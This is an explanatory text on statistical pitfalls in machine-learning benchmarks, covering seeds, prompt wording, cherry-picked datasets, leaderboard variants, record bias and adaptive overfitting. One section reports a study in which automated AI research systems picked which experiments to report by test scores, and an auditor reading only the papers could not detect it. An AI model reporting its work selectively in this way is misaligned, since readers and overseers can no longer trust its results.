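Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variation between answers but not the variation from the choice of questions. Wang found that the variation between answers was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so averaging can make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

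If answer sampling accounted for half the variance in the worked example, sampling ten answers per question would cut the standard error from 0.71 to 0.52 points. The lead would also change, because it would no longer depend on a single lucky or unlucky answer to each question.

Some researchers try to remove this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, but Miller advises against it. In a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between repeated answers to the same question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between repeated answers disappears, but the variance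 between questions rises to 1/4. The score looks stable when researchers rerun the test, but it is no more precise as an estimate of accuracy on other questions.

Prompt wording adds variation that neither more questions nor more answers can remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, a spread as large as the lead in the worked example. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in Messing's estimate of overall accuracy, because the choice of questions contributed far more. Wording's share would grow in a test with more questions.

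When two models receive the same prompt, part of this effect is the same for both, and only the difference changes the lead. Suppose the lead varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With a single prompt, the standard error in the worked example rises from 0.71 to 0.87 points. With 20,000 questions it would be 0.55 instead of 0.22, and adding more questions could never bring it below 0.5.

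When another language model judges the answers, the choice of judge can affect scores more than the wording of the prompt does. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance, their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

### Small gains and few seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a cautious test for researchers who can do only a few training runs. The researcher trains the old and new methods with the same seeds and records the difference in accuracy for each seed. The new method has to pass two checks. First, a bootstrap confidence interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed differences, must lie entirely above zero. Second, a sign-flip test must give a p-value below 0.05. This test repeatedly assigns a random plus or minus sign to each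 difference and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Du tried this with three seeds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10N (a version with human labelling errors) and AG News (news items to sort by topic). One of the changes, label smoothing, trains a model to be slightly less certain of each label.

| Data and change | Average gain (points) | 95% bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p-value | Unpaired t-test p-value |
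|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing and more varied images | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing and more varied images | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
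| AG News, label smoothing and randomly hidden words | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

None of the gains passed both checks, but no gain of any size could have. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and two of these (all plus and all minus) are always at least as extreme as the observed result. The p-value therefore cannot be below 2/8, or 0.25, apart from small errors caused by sampling the patterns at random. Du presents the lack of passing gains as a safeguard against exaggerated claims, and suggests that the test becomes useful with five seeds. The minimum p-value with five seeds is 2/32, or 0.063, and it takes six seeds to get below 0.05.

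The bootstrap interval has the opposite weakness. If a new method is no better than the old one, all three differences will still be positive about one time in eight, and the whole interval will then lie above zero.

Du also compared identical models to look for false positives. The models used the same seeds, so every difference in score was exactly zero. This shows that the training was reproducible but does not measure the false-positive rate. Pairing seeds is still good practice, but the protocol covers only variation between training runs. All the runs used the same test items, so a researcher would need to calculate the variation due to the choice of items separately.

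### How often a narrow win repeats

Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, calculated how often a significant win would be significant again with new data. In one example, a classifier beats another on 29 of 44 datasets, which gives p = 0.0488. If its true chance of winning on a dataset is 29/44, it has a 57% chance of winning on at least 29 of 44 new datasets. But the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%, so the 95% interval for the probability of replication runs from 2.5% to 99%.

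Berrar also studied cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. With this method, a result with p = 0.05 has an estimated 52% chance of replicating. To check this, Berrar simulated a comparison of two standard classifiers 1,000 times. The average result was close to p = 0.05, and 449 of the comparisons were significant.

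Berrar concludes that researchers who want a 95% chance of replication should aim for a p-value of about 0.003, but that threshold is too lenient for a single large test set. In ten-fold cross-validation, p = 0.003 requires a difference of about 4.1 standard errors because the significance test uses only ten results. With a test set of 2,000 questions, it requires only 3 standard errors.

In the worked example, the lead would have to be about 2.5 points (p = 0.0003) to have a 95% chance of being confirmed on 2,000 new questions. All these estimates ignore the winner's curse, so the real chances are lower.

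### The Bayesian alternative

Williams cites the American Statistical Association's warnings about p-values and recommends replacing significance tests with a Bayesian estimate of how much better one model is than another. The method assigns a probability to each possible difference and updates these probabilities with the data. The researcher chooses a **region of practical equivalence**, a range of differences too small to matter. Williams would call one model better only if there is, for example, a 95% probability that its advantage lies outside that region.

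One of Williams's examples compares two programs on 1,000 pairs of sentences that mix Danish and English. In each pair, the program had to pick the sentence that a person had produced. When the programs disagreed, a graph neural network was right 198 times and a large language model 159 times (p = 0.045). The Bayesian analysis gave a 57% probability that the graph network was better by a margin that matters and a 43% probability that the two were practically equivalent, so Williams left the question open. For Turkish and English, the language model was right in 64 disagreements and the graph network in 30, and both the significance test and the Bayesian analysis favoured the language model.

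In the worked example, the same method gives about a 98% probability that the new model is better at all, but only a 72% probability that it is better by enough to matter. These figures are more informative than p = 0.048 alone. The second is lower because it excludes leads within the region of equivalence, here up to about 1 point, not because the method is Bayesian. An ordinary one-sided test of whether the lead exceeds 1 point gives p = 0.28, which matches the 28% probability under the Bayesian method that it does not.

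The result also depends on how the researcher defines the region. Williams's default for right-or-wrong answers treats the models as equivalent if each wins between about 45% and 55% of their disagreements. This allows a lead of up to 1 point if the models disagree on 10% of questions, and up to 2 points if they disagree on 20%. A user who cares about accuracy would have no reason to allow a larger lead because the models disagree more often, so it makes more sense to set the region in percentage points before running the test.

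## Selective choices in machine-learning experiments

The p-value of 0.048 for the 1.4-point lead is valid if the researchers trained one new model and tested it once. But they may have tried dozens of versions, and they don't have to report this. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 40 practices that fall short of fraud but can make a model look better than it is. The table matches some common practices with their counterparts in other sciences. A **checkpoint** is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

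| In other sciences | In machine learning | How it can happen without intent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several outcomes | Choosing the metric after seeing the scores | Several metrics are standard, and one seems to suit the task |
| Reporting the subgroup that responded | Choosing the datasets on which the new method wins | Computing is expensive, so researchers have to leave some datasets out |
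| Optional stopping | Reporting the checkpoint with the best test score, or adding seeds until a lead appears | Software keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint automatically |
| Trying several adjustments or rules for outliers | Changing the prompt, or the way of extracting answers | A low score looks like a bug and a high one does not, so only low scores get a second look |
| Calling failed experiments pilot studies | Reporting the best seed or variant and leaving out the rest | Failed variants seem like unfinished drafts |
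| Choosing among significance tests | Choosing the test or the cross-validation settings | No setting is standard |
| Comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one | Tuning the new method more than the baseline | Researchers know their own method best and copy the baseline's default settings |

None of these practices requires an intention to mislead, and researchers may not even notice some of them. They may investigate only the disappointing runs without realizing they have made a choice, whereas anyone who reports the best of ten seeds must know about the other nine.

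Researchers can safely try many seeds, checkpoints, prompts or variants if they choose among them by validation scores, because the winner's score on an untouched test set is still a fair estimate of its performance. If they choose by test scores instead, the winner's test score is likely to be too high.

Each choice also multiplies the number of possible experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a study that could reasonably use a dozen prompt wordings, several temperatures and three families of models, each with several versions. Even with only three temperatures and two versions per family, that makes 216 possible experiments, before any choices about retries, answer extraction or metrics.

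### Selection by automated systems

Selection can occur without any human choosing a result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems' language models could not have seen it before. A program had to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule.

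Both systems used test scores to decide which experiments to report, favouring those with high scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either chose metrics to make its results look better.

In another experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty, given only coded names and the best previous score on each. They tended to choose either datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. Choosing the first few is arbitrary rather than biased, but a reader of the finished paper could not tell which method was used.

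An AI auditor that read only the finished papers judged whether they contained these flaws with 51% accuracy, about as good as guessing. When it also read the logs and code, its accuracy was 74%.

### The best of 20 variants

Suppose the researchers in the worked example train 20 variants of their method, none of them truly better or worse than the old model. They score all 20 on the same 2,000 questions and report the best. Each variant's results differ from the old model's on 10% of the questions, so the standard error of its measured lead is still 0.71 points.

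If the 20 leads are independent, the largest will be 1.87 standard errors above zero on average, by the expected-maximum formula given earlier. That is a lead of about 1.3 points. Each variant has a 2.5% chance of beating the old model significantly, because half of all false positives are significant losses. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%.

The 1.4-point lead is therefore close to what the best of 20 variants with no real benefit would achieve by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would raise its p-value from 0.048 to 0.96.

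Independence is an extreme assumption here, because all the variants face the same old model and usually resemble each other. Let d be the share of questions on which two variants disagree with each other. The variance of the difference between their leads is then d per question, so

d = 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × covariance,

and the correlation between the two leads is 1 − d/0.20. The leads are independent only if the variants disagree with each other on 20% of the questions, twice as often as either disagrees with the old model. Versions of one method are likely to agree more than that.

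| Disagreement between variants | Correlation between leads | Average lead of the best of 20 | Chance of at least one significant win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.3 points | 40% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 points | 21% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.7 points | 13% |

Correlation reduces the problem, but even in the last row, the chance of a false win is about five times the 2.5% for a single variant.

Picking the best seed is an especially poor way to find a better model. With Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, the best of 20 seeds would score about 0.28 points above average on the test set but only about 0.01 points above average on new images.

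### Unequal tuning

Researchers who tune their own method more than the baseline can give it an advantage in two ways, the first of which is luck. If they choose among 20 versions of the new method by test score but run the baseline once, the new method gains 0.9 points on average for the case in the middle row of the table. If they also choose the best of 20 equally varied versions of the baseline, the two advantages cancel on average.

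Trying more hyperparameter settings tends to give a method higher true accuracy, even when the setting is chosen by validation scores. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who could identify the best setting without error would gain 1.9 points on average from trying 20 settings and 1.2 points from trying five. The method with 20 tries would therefore lead by about 0.7 points.

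That lead would persist on any number of new test questions, because the tuned model really is better. But the paper wrongly credits the method with an improvement that came from the tuning, and no significance test on the two finished models can detect this mistake.

Researchers have repeatedly found that older methods catch up when they are tuned as thoroughly as newer ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran large automatic hyperparameter searches for several kinds of language model. The LSTM, a design from 1997, outperformed newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) found that most versions of generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

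Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) give more examples in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. A 2009 review of search-engine research, *Improvements that don't add up*, found that many studies reported significant gains over weak baselines but did not beat the best earlier results. In 2020, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* found that gains in metric learning were inflated, partly because studies compared networks of different designs and sizes. A third example involves a missing baseline more than a badly tuned one. Transformers, the design behind most language models, became popular for forecasting, but a 2022 study found that a simple one-layer linear model beat them on several datasets.

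These examples show that unequal comparisons have misled whole fields, sometimes for years. We cannot estimate from them what share of published gains would disappear under equal comparisons, because researchers are more likely to recheck gains they already doubt, and it is more newsworthy to find that the old method still wins than to confirm that the new one is better.

### Choosing datasets

Roque and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of forecasting methods. They ran 13 methods, from simple statistical rules to neural networks, on 13 standard datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets.

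With four chosen datasets, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first, and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, 12 could reach the top three. Using more datasets helps, but with six, ten methods could still reach the top three. The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet Informer could look like the best method on a selection of as many as five datasets, and TCN on as many as six.

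For each method, Roque and colleagues report the most favourable of the 715 possible choices of four datasets from 13. Their study therefore measures how much researchers could cherry-pick, not how much they do. They also use "cherry-picking" for a random choice of too few datasets, which can make the wrong method look best but does not favour the researcher's own method. They calculate that using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

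In an older demonstration, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of datasets, proposed a deliberately bad method that throws away the first quarter of each time series before classifying it. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets in a selected sample but was no improvement on the full archive. The paper observes that outsiders have almost no way of knowing whether researchers chose their datasets before or after seeing the results. It quotes one paper that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets and described them only as "small-scale".

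Results can also depend on such choices when nobody has a method to promote. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed a neutral benchmark study, one that compares existing methods without introducing a new one. The ranking of the methods varied with the design and analysis options chosen. A neutral researcher has less reason to prefer one ranking, but readers who see only one cannot tell how much it depends on those choices.

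### Cross-validation settings

Researchers working with small medical datasets often rely on cross-validation. They choose how many parts, or folds, to divide the data into, and how often to reshuffle the data and repeat the procedure. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues studied whether these settings alone could make one classifier look significantly better than another.

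The researchers built pairs of classifiers in which neither had a designed advantage. In each fold, they trained one simple model, made two copies, and shifted the copies' parameters by the same random amount in opposite directions. For each setting, they compared the copies 100 times on three sets of brain scans, where the task was to identify Alzheimer's disease, autism or a child's sex.

Researchers commonly run a paired t-test on the accuracy scores from all the cross-validation folds and repetitions. In the data on children, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. Going from two folds to 50 raised it by 7 points.

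The t-test counts every score as new evidence, even though each repetition only reshuffles the same children. Ten repetitions produce ten times as many scores, which can shrink the calculated standard error by a factor of about √10. A difference of one standard error can then look like a difference of about three. A corrected t-test reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The results of McNemar's test, and of a similar test for another measure of accuracy, depended less on the number of folds.

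Not all of these significant results are strictly false positives. The two copies kept the same random shift in every fold, so one may really have been slightly more accurate than the other. But a test result that depends on how often the researchers reshuffled the data is a poor basis for choosing a model.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared all ten pairs of five standard classifiers. They tried four significance tests with 25 cross-validation settings, giving 100 ways to compare each pair. In the data on children, no pair differed significantly in all 100 comparisons, but at least nine of the ten pairs did in some. A researcher who wanted a significant difference could almost always have found one without changing either model.

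### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means that users would prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the score of only the one they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

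The researchers also tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena's operators replied that the intervals around the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. They are right, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. With that much noise in each score, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above their true score.

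The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper is inconsistent about the result, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. Their own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

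A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. If a model wins about half of 3,000 votes, its score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical models should then be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less because some votes are ties. With fewer votes, as in Cohere's experiment, the advantage is larger.

The operators also argue that the simulation confused luck with real differences between variants. They say that helping a company find a truly better variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. The shrinkage formula for the best painkiller applies here too. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10, the best one keeps 80% of its lead over the average when new users vote, so most of the lead is real, at least as a measure of what Arena's users like.

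This is a good answer to the claim that private testing inflates scores by 100 points, but not to the complaint about fairness. A company that tests 27 variants can overtake a rival that tests only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. The operators say that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues suspect that only some providers knew this. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the operators' first response for ignoring the central issue, that companies could publish only their best score.

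Arena has since changed its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marked a score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena (2026) treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public.

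Fresh votes can correct for luck because they are cast after the selection, but they remove the bias entirely only if the old votes are left out. If 3,000 early votes made a score 11 points too high and Arena pooled them with 2,000 fresh ones, the score would still be about 7 points too high.

### The record as a maximum

A record score can be too high even if every researcher is scrupulous and submits a single model. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) imagine a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 independent entrants, there is an 18% chance that somebody does, and that person would appear to have invented a program that predicts coin flips with at least 90% accuracy.

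The bias follows from the definition of a record. Let θ₁ to θₘ be the true accuracies of m models and θ̂₁ to θ̂ₘ their scores on one test. The highest score can never be lower than the score of the truly best model, and that model's score is right on average. Therefore

E[max(θ̂₁, …, θ̂ₘ)] ≥ E[θ̂_best] = θ_best.

The record score is too high on average whenever another model could beat the best one by luck, even if every individual score is unbiased.

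Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers on a test set of 3,000 examples. In each case, the best classifier had an expected true accuracy of 90%.

| Classifiers | Average record |
|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 91.7% |
| Differing in true accuracy, independent | 91.3% |
| Equally good, correlated | 91.4% |
| Differing in true accuracy, correlated | 91.0% |

The last row is the most realistic, because competing models differ in quality and often learn from the same data. Its bias of 1 point is similar to the leads that many papers report. Larger test sets reduce this bias. For equally good, independent classifiers, the average record falls to 91.0% with 10,000 test examples and rises to 92.9% with 1,000.

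They also examined three competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. To estimate the best true accuracy, they pulled all the scores towards a common value until the expected top score matched the observed one. In a competition to predict obesity risk, with 3,558 teams, this lowered the best accuracy from 91.2% to 90.5%. The difference is small, but about a quarter of the teams had scored above 90.5%, so finishing first is weak evidence of having the best model.

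The correction was much larger in a competition to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer. The competition scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The winner scored 0.949, and the corrected estimate was 0.899. Fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed melanomas, so the result depended on a small number of cases. The drop of 0.05 is probably too large, because the calculation assumed that the models were independent, which exaggerates the bias. The true value is unknown.

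The third competition is a counterexample. Among 3,752 teams identifying diseases of the cassava plant, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4%. No other team fell within the winner's 95% confidence interval, and the simulated records were lower than the real one. With a lead and a test set this large, luck among many entrants is an unlikely explanation for the win, but it usually can't be ruled out when the lead is marginal.

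An inflated record also makes it harder to recognize real progress. In the simulation with equally good, independent classifiers, Møllersen and Holsbø added a new one with a true accuracy of 91.1%, about 1 point better than the others. It had only a 10% chance of reaching the average record of 91.7% set by the others, so it would usually be rejected if only record-breaking methods were published.

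## Repeated use of the same test set

Researchers often use the same benchmark for years and know how earlier models scored on it before they build a new model. Picking the best of 20 variants inflates a score because of the number of attempts. Reuse adds another problem, because each new model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, and therefore on chance features of the test set. Fitting these features by repeatedly using scores to guide choices is called **adaptive overfitting**, and it can happen even if no researcher ever sees a test question.

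### Fixed models and adaptive models

Suppose researchers fix k models in advance and then score them all on n test examples. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the score is more than ε away from the true accuracy to 2e^(−2ε²n). Adding up this probability for k models, as in the Bonferroni proof, gives at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). If we want that total to be no more than δ, then

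ε = √[ln(2k/δ) / (2n)].

With 2,000 questions, there is a 95% probability (δ = 5%) that the largest error is at most 3.0 points for one model, 5.1 points for 1,000 models and 6.6 points for a million. This bound grows only with the square root of log k, where k is the number of models, so one test set can be used to score a huge number of models if they are fixed in advance.

The proof does not cover a model that someone chose using earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this without any knowledge of the task. For a test of yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

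1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each question, the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 2,000 questions, a kept list scores about 50.9% on average. The majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the final list scores about Φ(0.56√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Random lists submitted | Average score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
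|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.8% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53.6% | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 54.3% | 90% | 50% |

The exaggeration at first grows as √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for fixed models. To keep it constant, the test set would have to grow in proportion to k instead of log k. This happens because the attacker can keep or drop each of the k lists, so the final list is one of 2^k possible combinations. A valid bound has to cover all of them, so it grows with √(log 2^k), which is proportional to √k.

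Ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. The holdout set served as both validation and test data. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set. This final test was meaningless because the analyst had already used the same data to check each measurement, even though that check seems like a precaution.

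### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a method, called Thresholdout, for reusing a holdout set safely. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can only ask questions about the holdout set through a program. For each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
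2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training answer.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst whose results hold up therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set beyond that fact. The noise provides **differential privacy**, a guarantee that no single example has much influence on the answers, which keeps the analyst from gradually learning the holdout set's chance patterns. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst does not overfit the training data too often.

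In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout gave accuracies close to 50%. When 20 of the measurements were weakly related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about 4 points, which is larger than many published improvements. They also used less noise than their proof requires. The formula in the proof requires about 170 million holdout examples to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 1 point, even with a budget of one.

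### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get a better guarantee by answering fewer questions. A leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best model so far, not for every submission. Their method, the Ladder, works like this:

1. The organizer keeps a record of the best published score.
2. When a new model beats that score by more than a fixed margin, the organizer publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
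3. Otherwise, the organizer just repeats the old best score.

With a margin of 1 point, the record can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. A list of the record-setting submissions and their scores captures all the feedback. This allows far fewer possible histories than publishing every score, so the worst-case error falls from order √(k/n) to order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

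A more practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new model and the record holder. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, its scores stayed close to the models' true performance, while ordinary Kaggle scoring became strongly biased. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so this result shows only that the Ladder would not have disrupted it.

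The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts that one person controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still allow severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

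By 2019, researchers had used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for almost ten years, often tuning models directly on the test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports results on new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

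| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

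Recht and colleagues split each model's drop into three parts:

original score − new score = (original score − true accuracy on the original population) + (true accuracy on the original population − true accuracy on the new one) + (true accuracy on the new population − new score).

The first part includes any adaptive overfitting. The second comes from the new images being harder or easier, and the third comes from chance in sampling them. With 10,000 images, chance explains a difference of about 1 point, but not one of 11 points.

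Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptive overfitting explained the drops, newer models should have lost more, because researchers had had longer to tune them to the original test set.

Harder images are a more likely explanation for the drop. In the ImageNet procedure, online workers select the photographs that show a given object. Recht and colleagues compared several new test sets, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and 2.1 points higher when an average of 93% had. The way researchers choose images can therefore change scores by more than the drop itself.

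The study rules out the worst case, that years of apparent progress applied only to particular test images. It does not rule out overfitting that affected every model about equally, as the paper acknowledges. Harder tests can also widen the gaps between models that used to score close to 100%, which might hide a little extra overfitting in the newer ones. The new tests also provide little evidence about narrow leads. PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared, but the 95% confidence interval for each new ImageNet score extends about 1 point either way.

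### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because most of its competitions randomly divide the test data into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end. Any systematic difference between the two scores is therefore probably due to overfitting rather than harder examples.

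*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points in most cases and about as often positive as negative. Five competitions had larger differences. Of these, one had not split its data randomly, one had data from only seven people, and three had very small test sets.

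Overfitting should be most visible among the submissions with the highest public scores. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, public scores were about 1 point too high in one competition, about 1 point too low in another, and showed no clear gap in the other two. Gaps larger than chance would predict were common, but with test sets this large, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary work, and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

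Exceptions do occur. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated data, which had nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard, but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores still tend to rise and fall together.

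This evidence covers many kinds of data and models, but competitors have a reason to avoid overfitting that benchmark researchers lack. A Kaggle team that fits the public data too closely loses the competition, whereas a researcher can publish the inflated score. An overestimate of 1 point is small compared with the total progress in a competition, but it is as large as many of the leads that papers report as new records.

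Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing hyperparameters by test score inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, trying 30 hyperparameter settings at a time, and compared the setting with the best test score to the setting with the best validation score. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but often by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split.

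When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings stayed essentially the same. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is unfair, because only the first model's score is inflated. The team chose settings at random, without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of picking the best of 30 attempts but not the effect of a long adaptive search.

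### Why the worst case is rare

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they build only on models that clearly beat the previous record, and ignore small differences in the other scores, they learn little about the test set. This would protect a field from the majority-vote attack, but researchers could still mistake a lucky record for a real improvement.

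The explanation works less well for benchmarks that report scores on several tasks. A model can be the best for some users but not for others, depending on how much weight they give each task, so there are many more records to set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k. If the number of criteria also grows with log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does for answering any k adaptive questions accurately.

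Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule for deciding which of two language models should answer each prompt, and the attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with the first kind of feedback and 95% with the second. These attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit the test set, and they leave open how often normal development runs into the problem.

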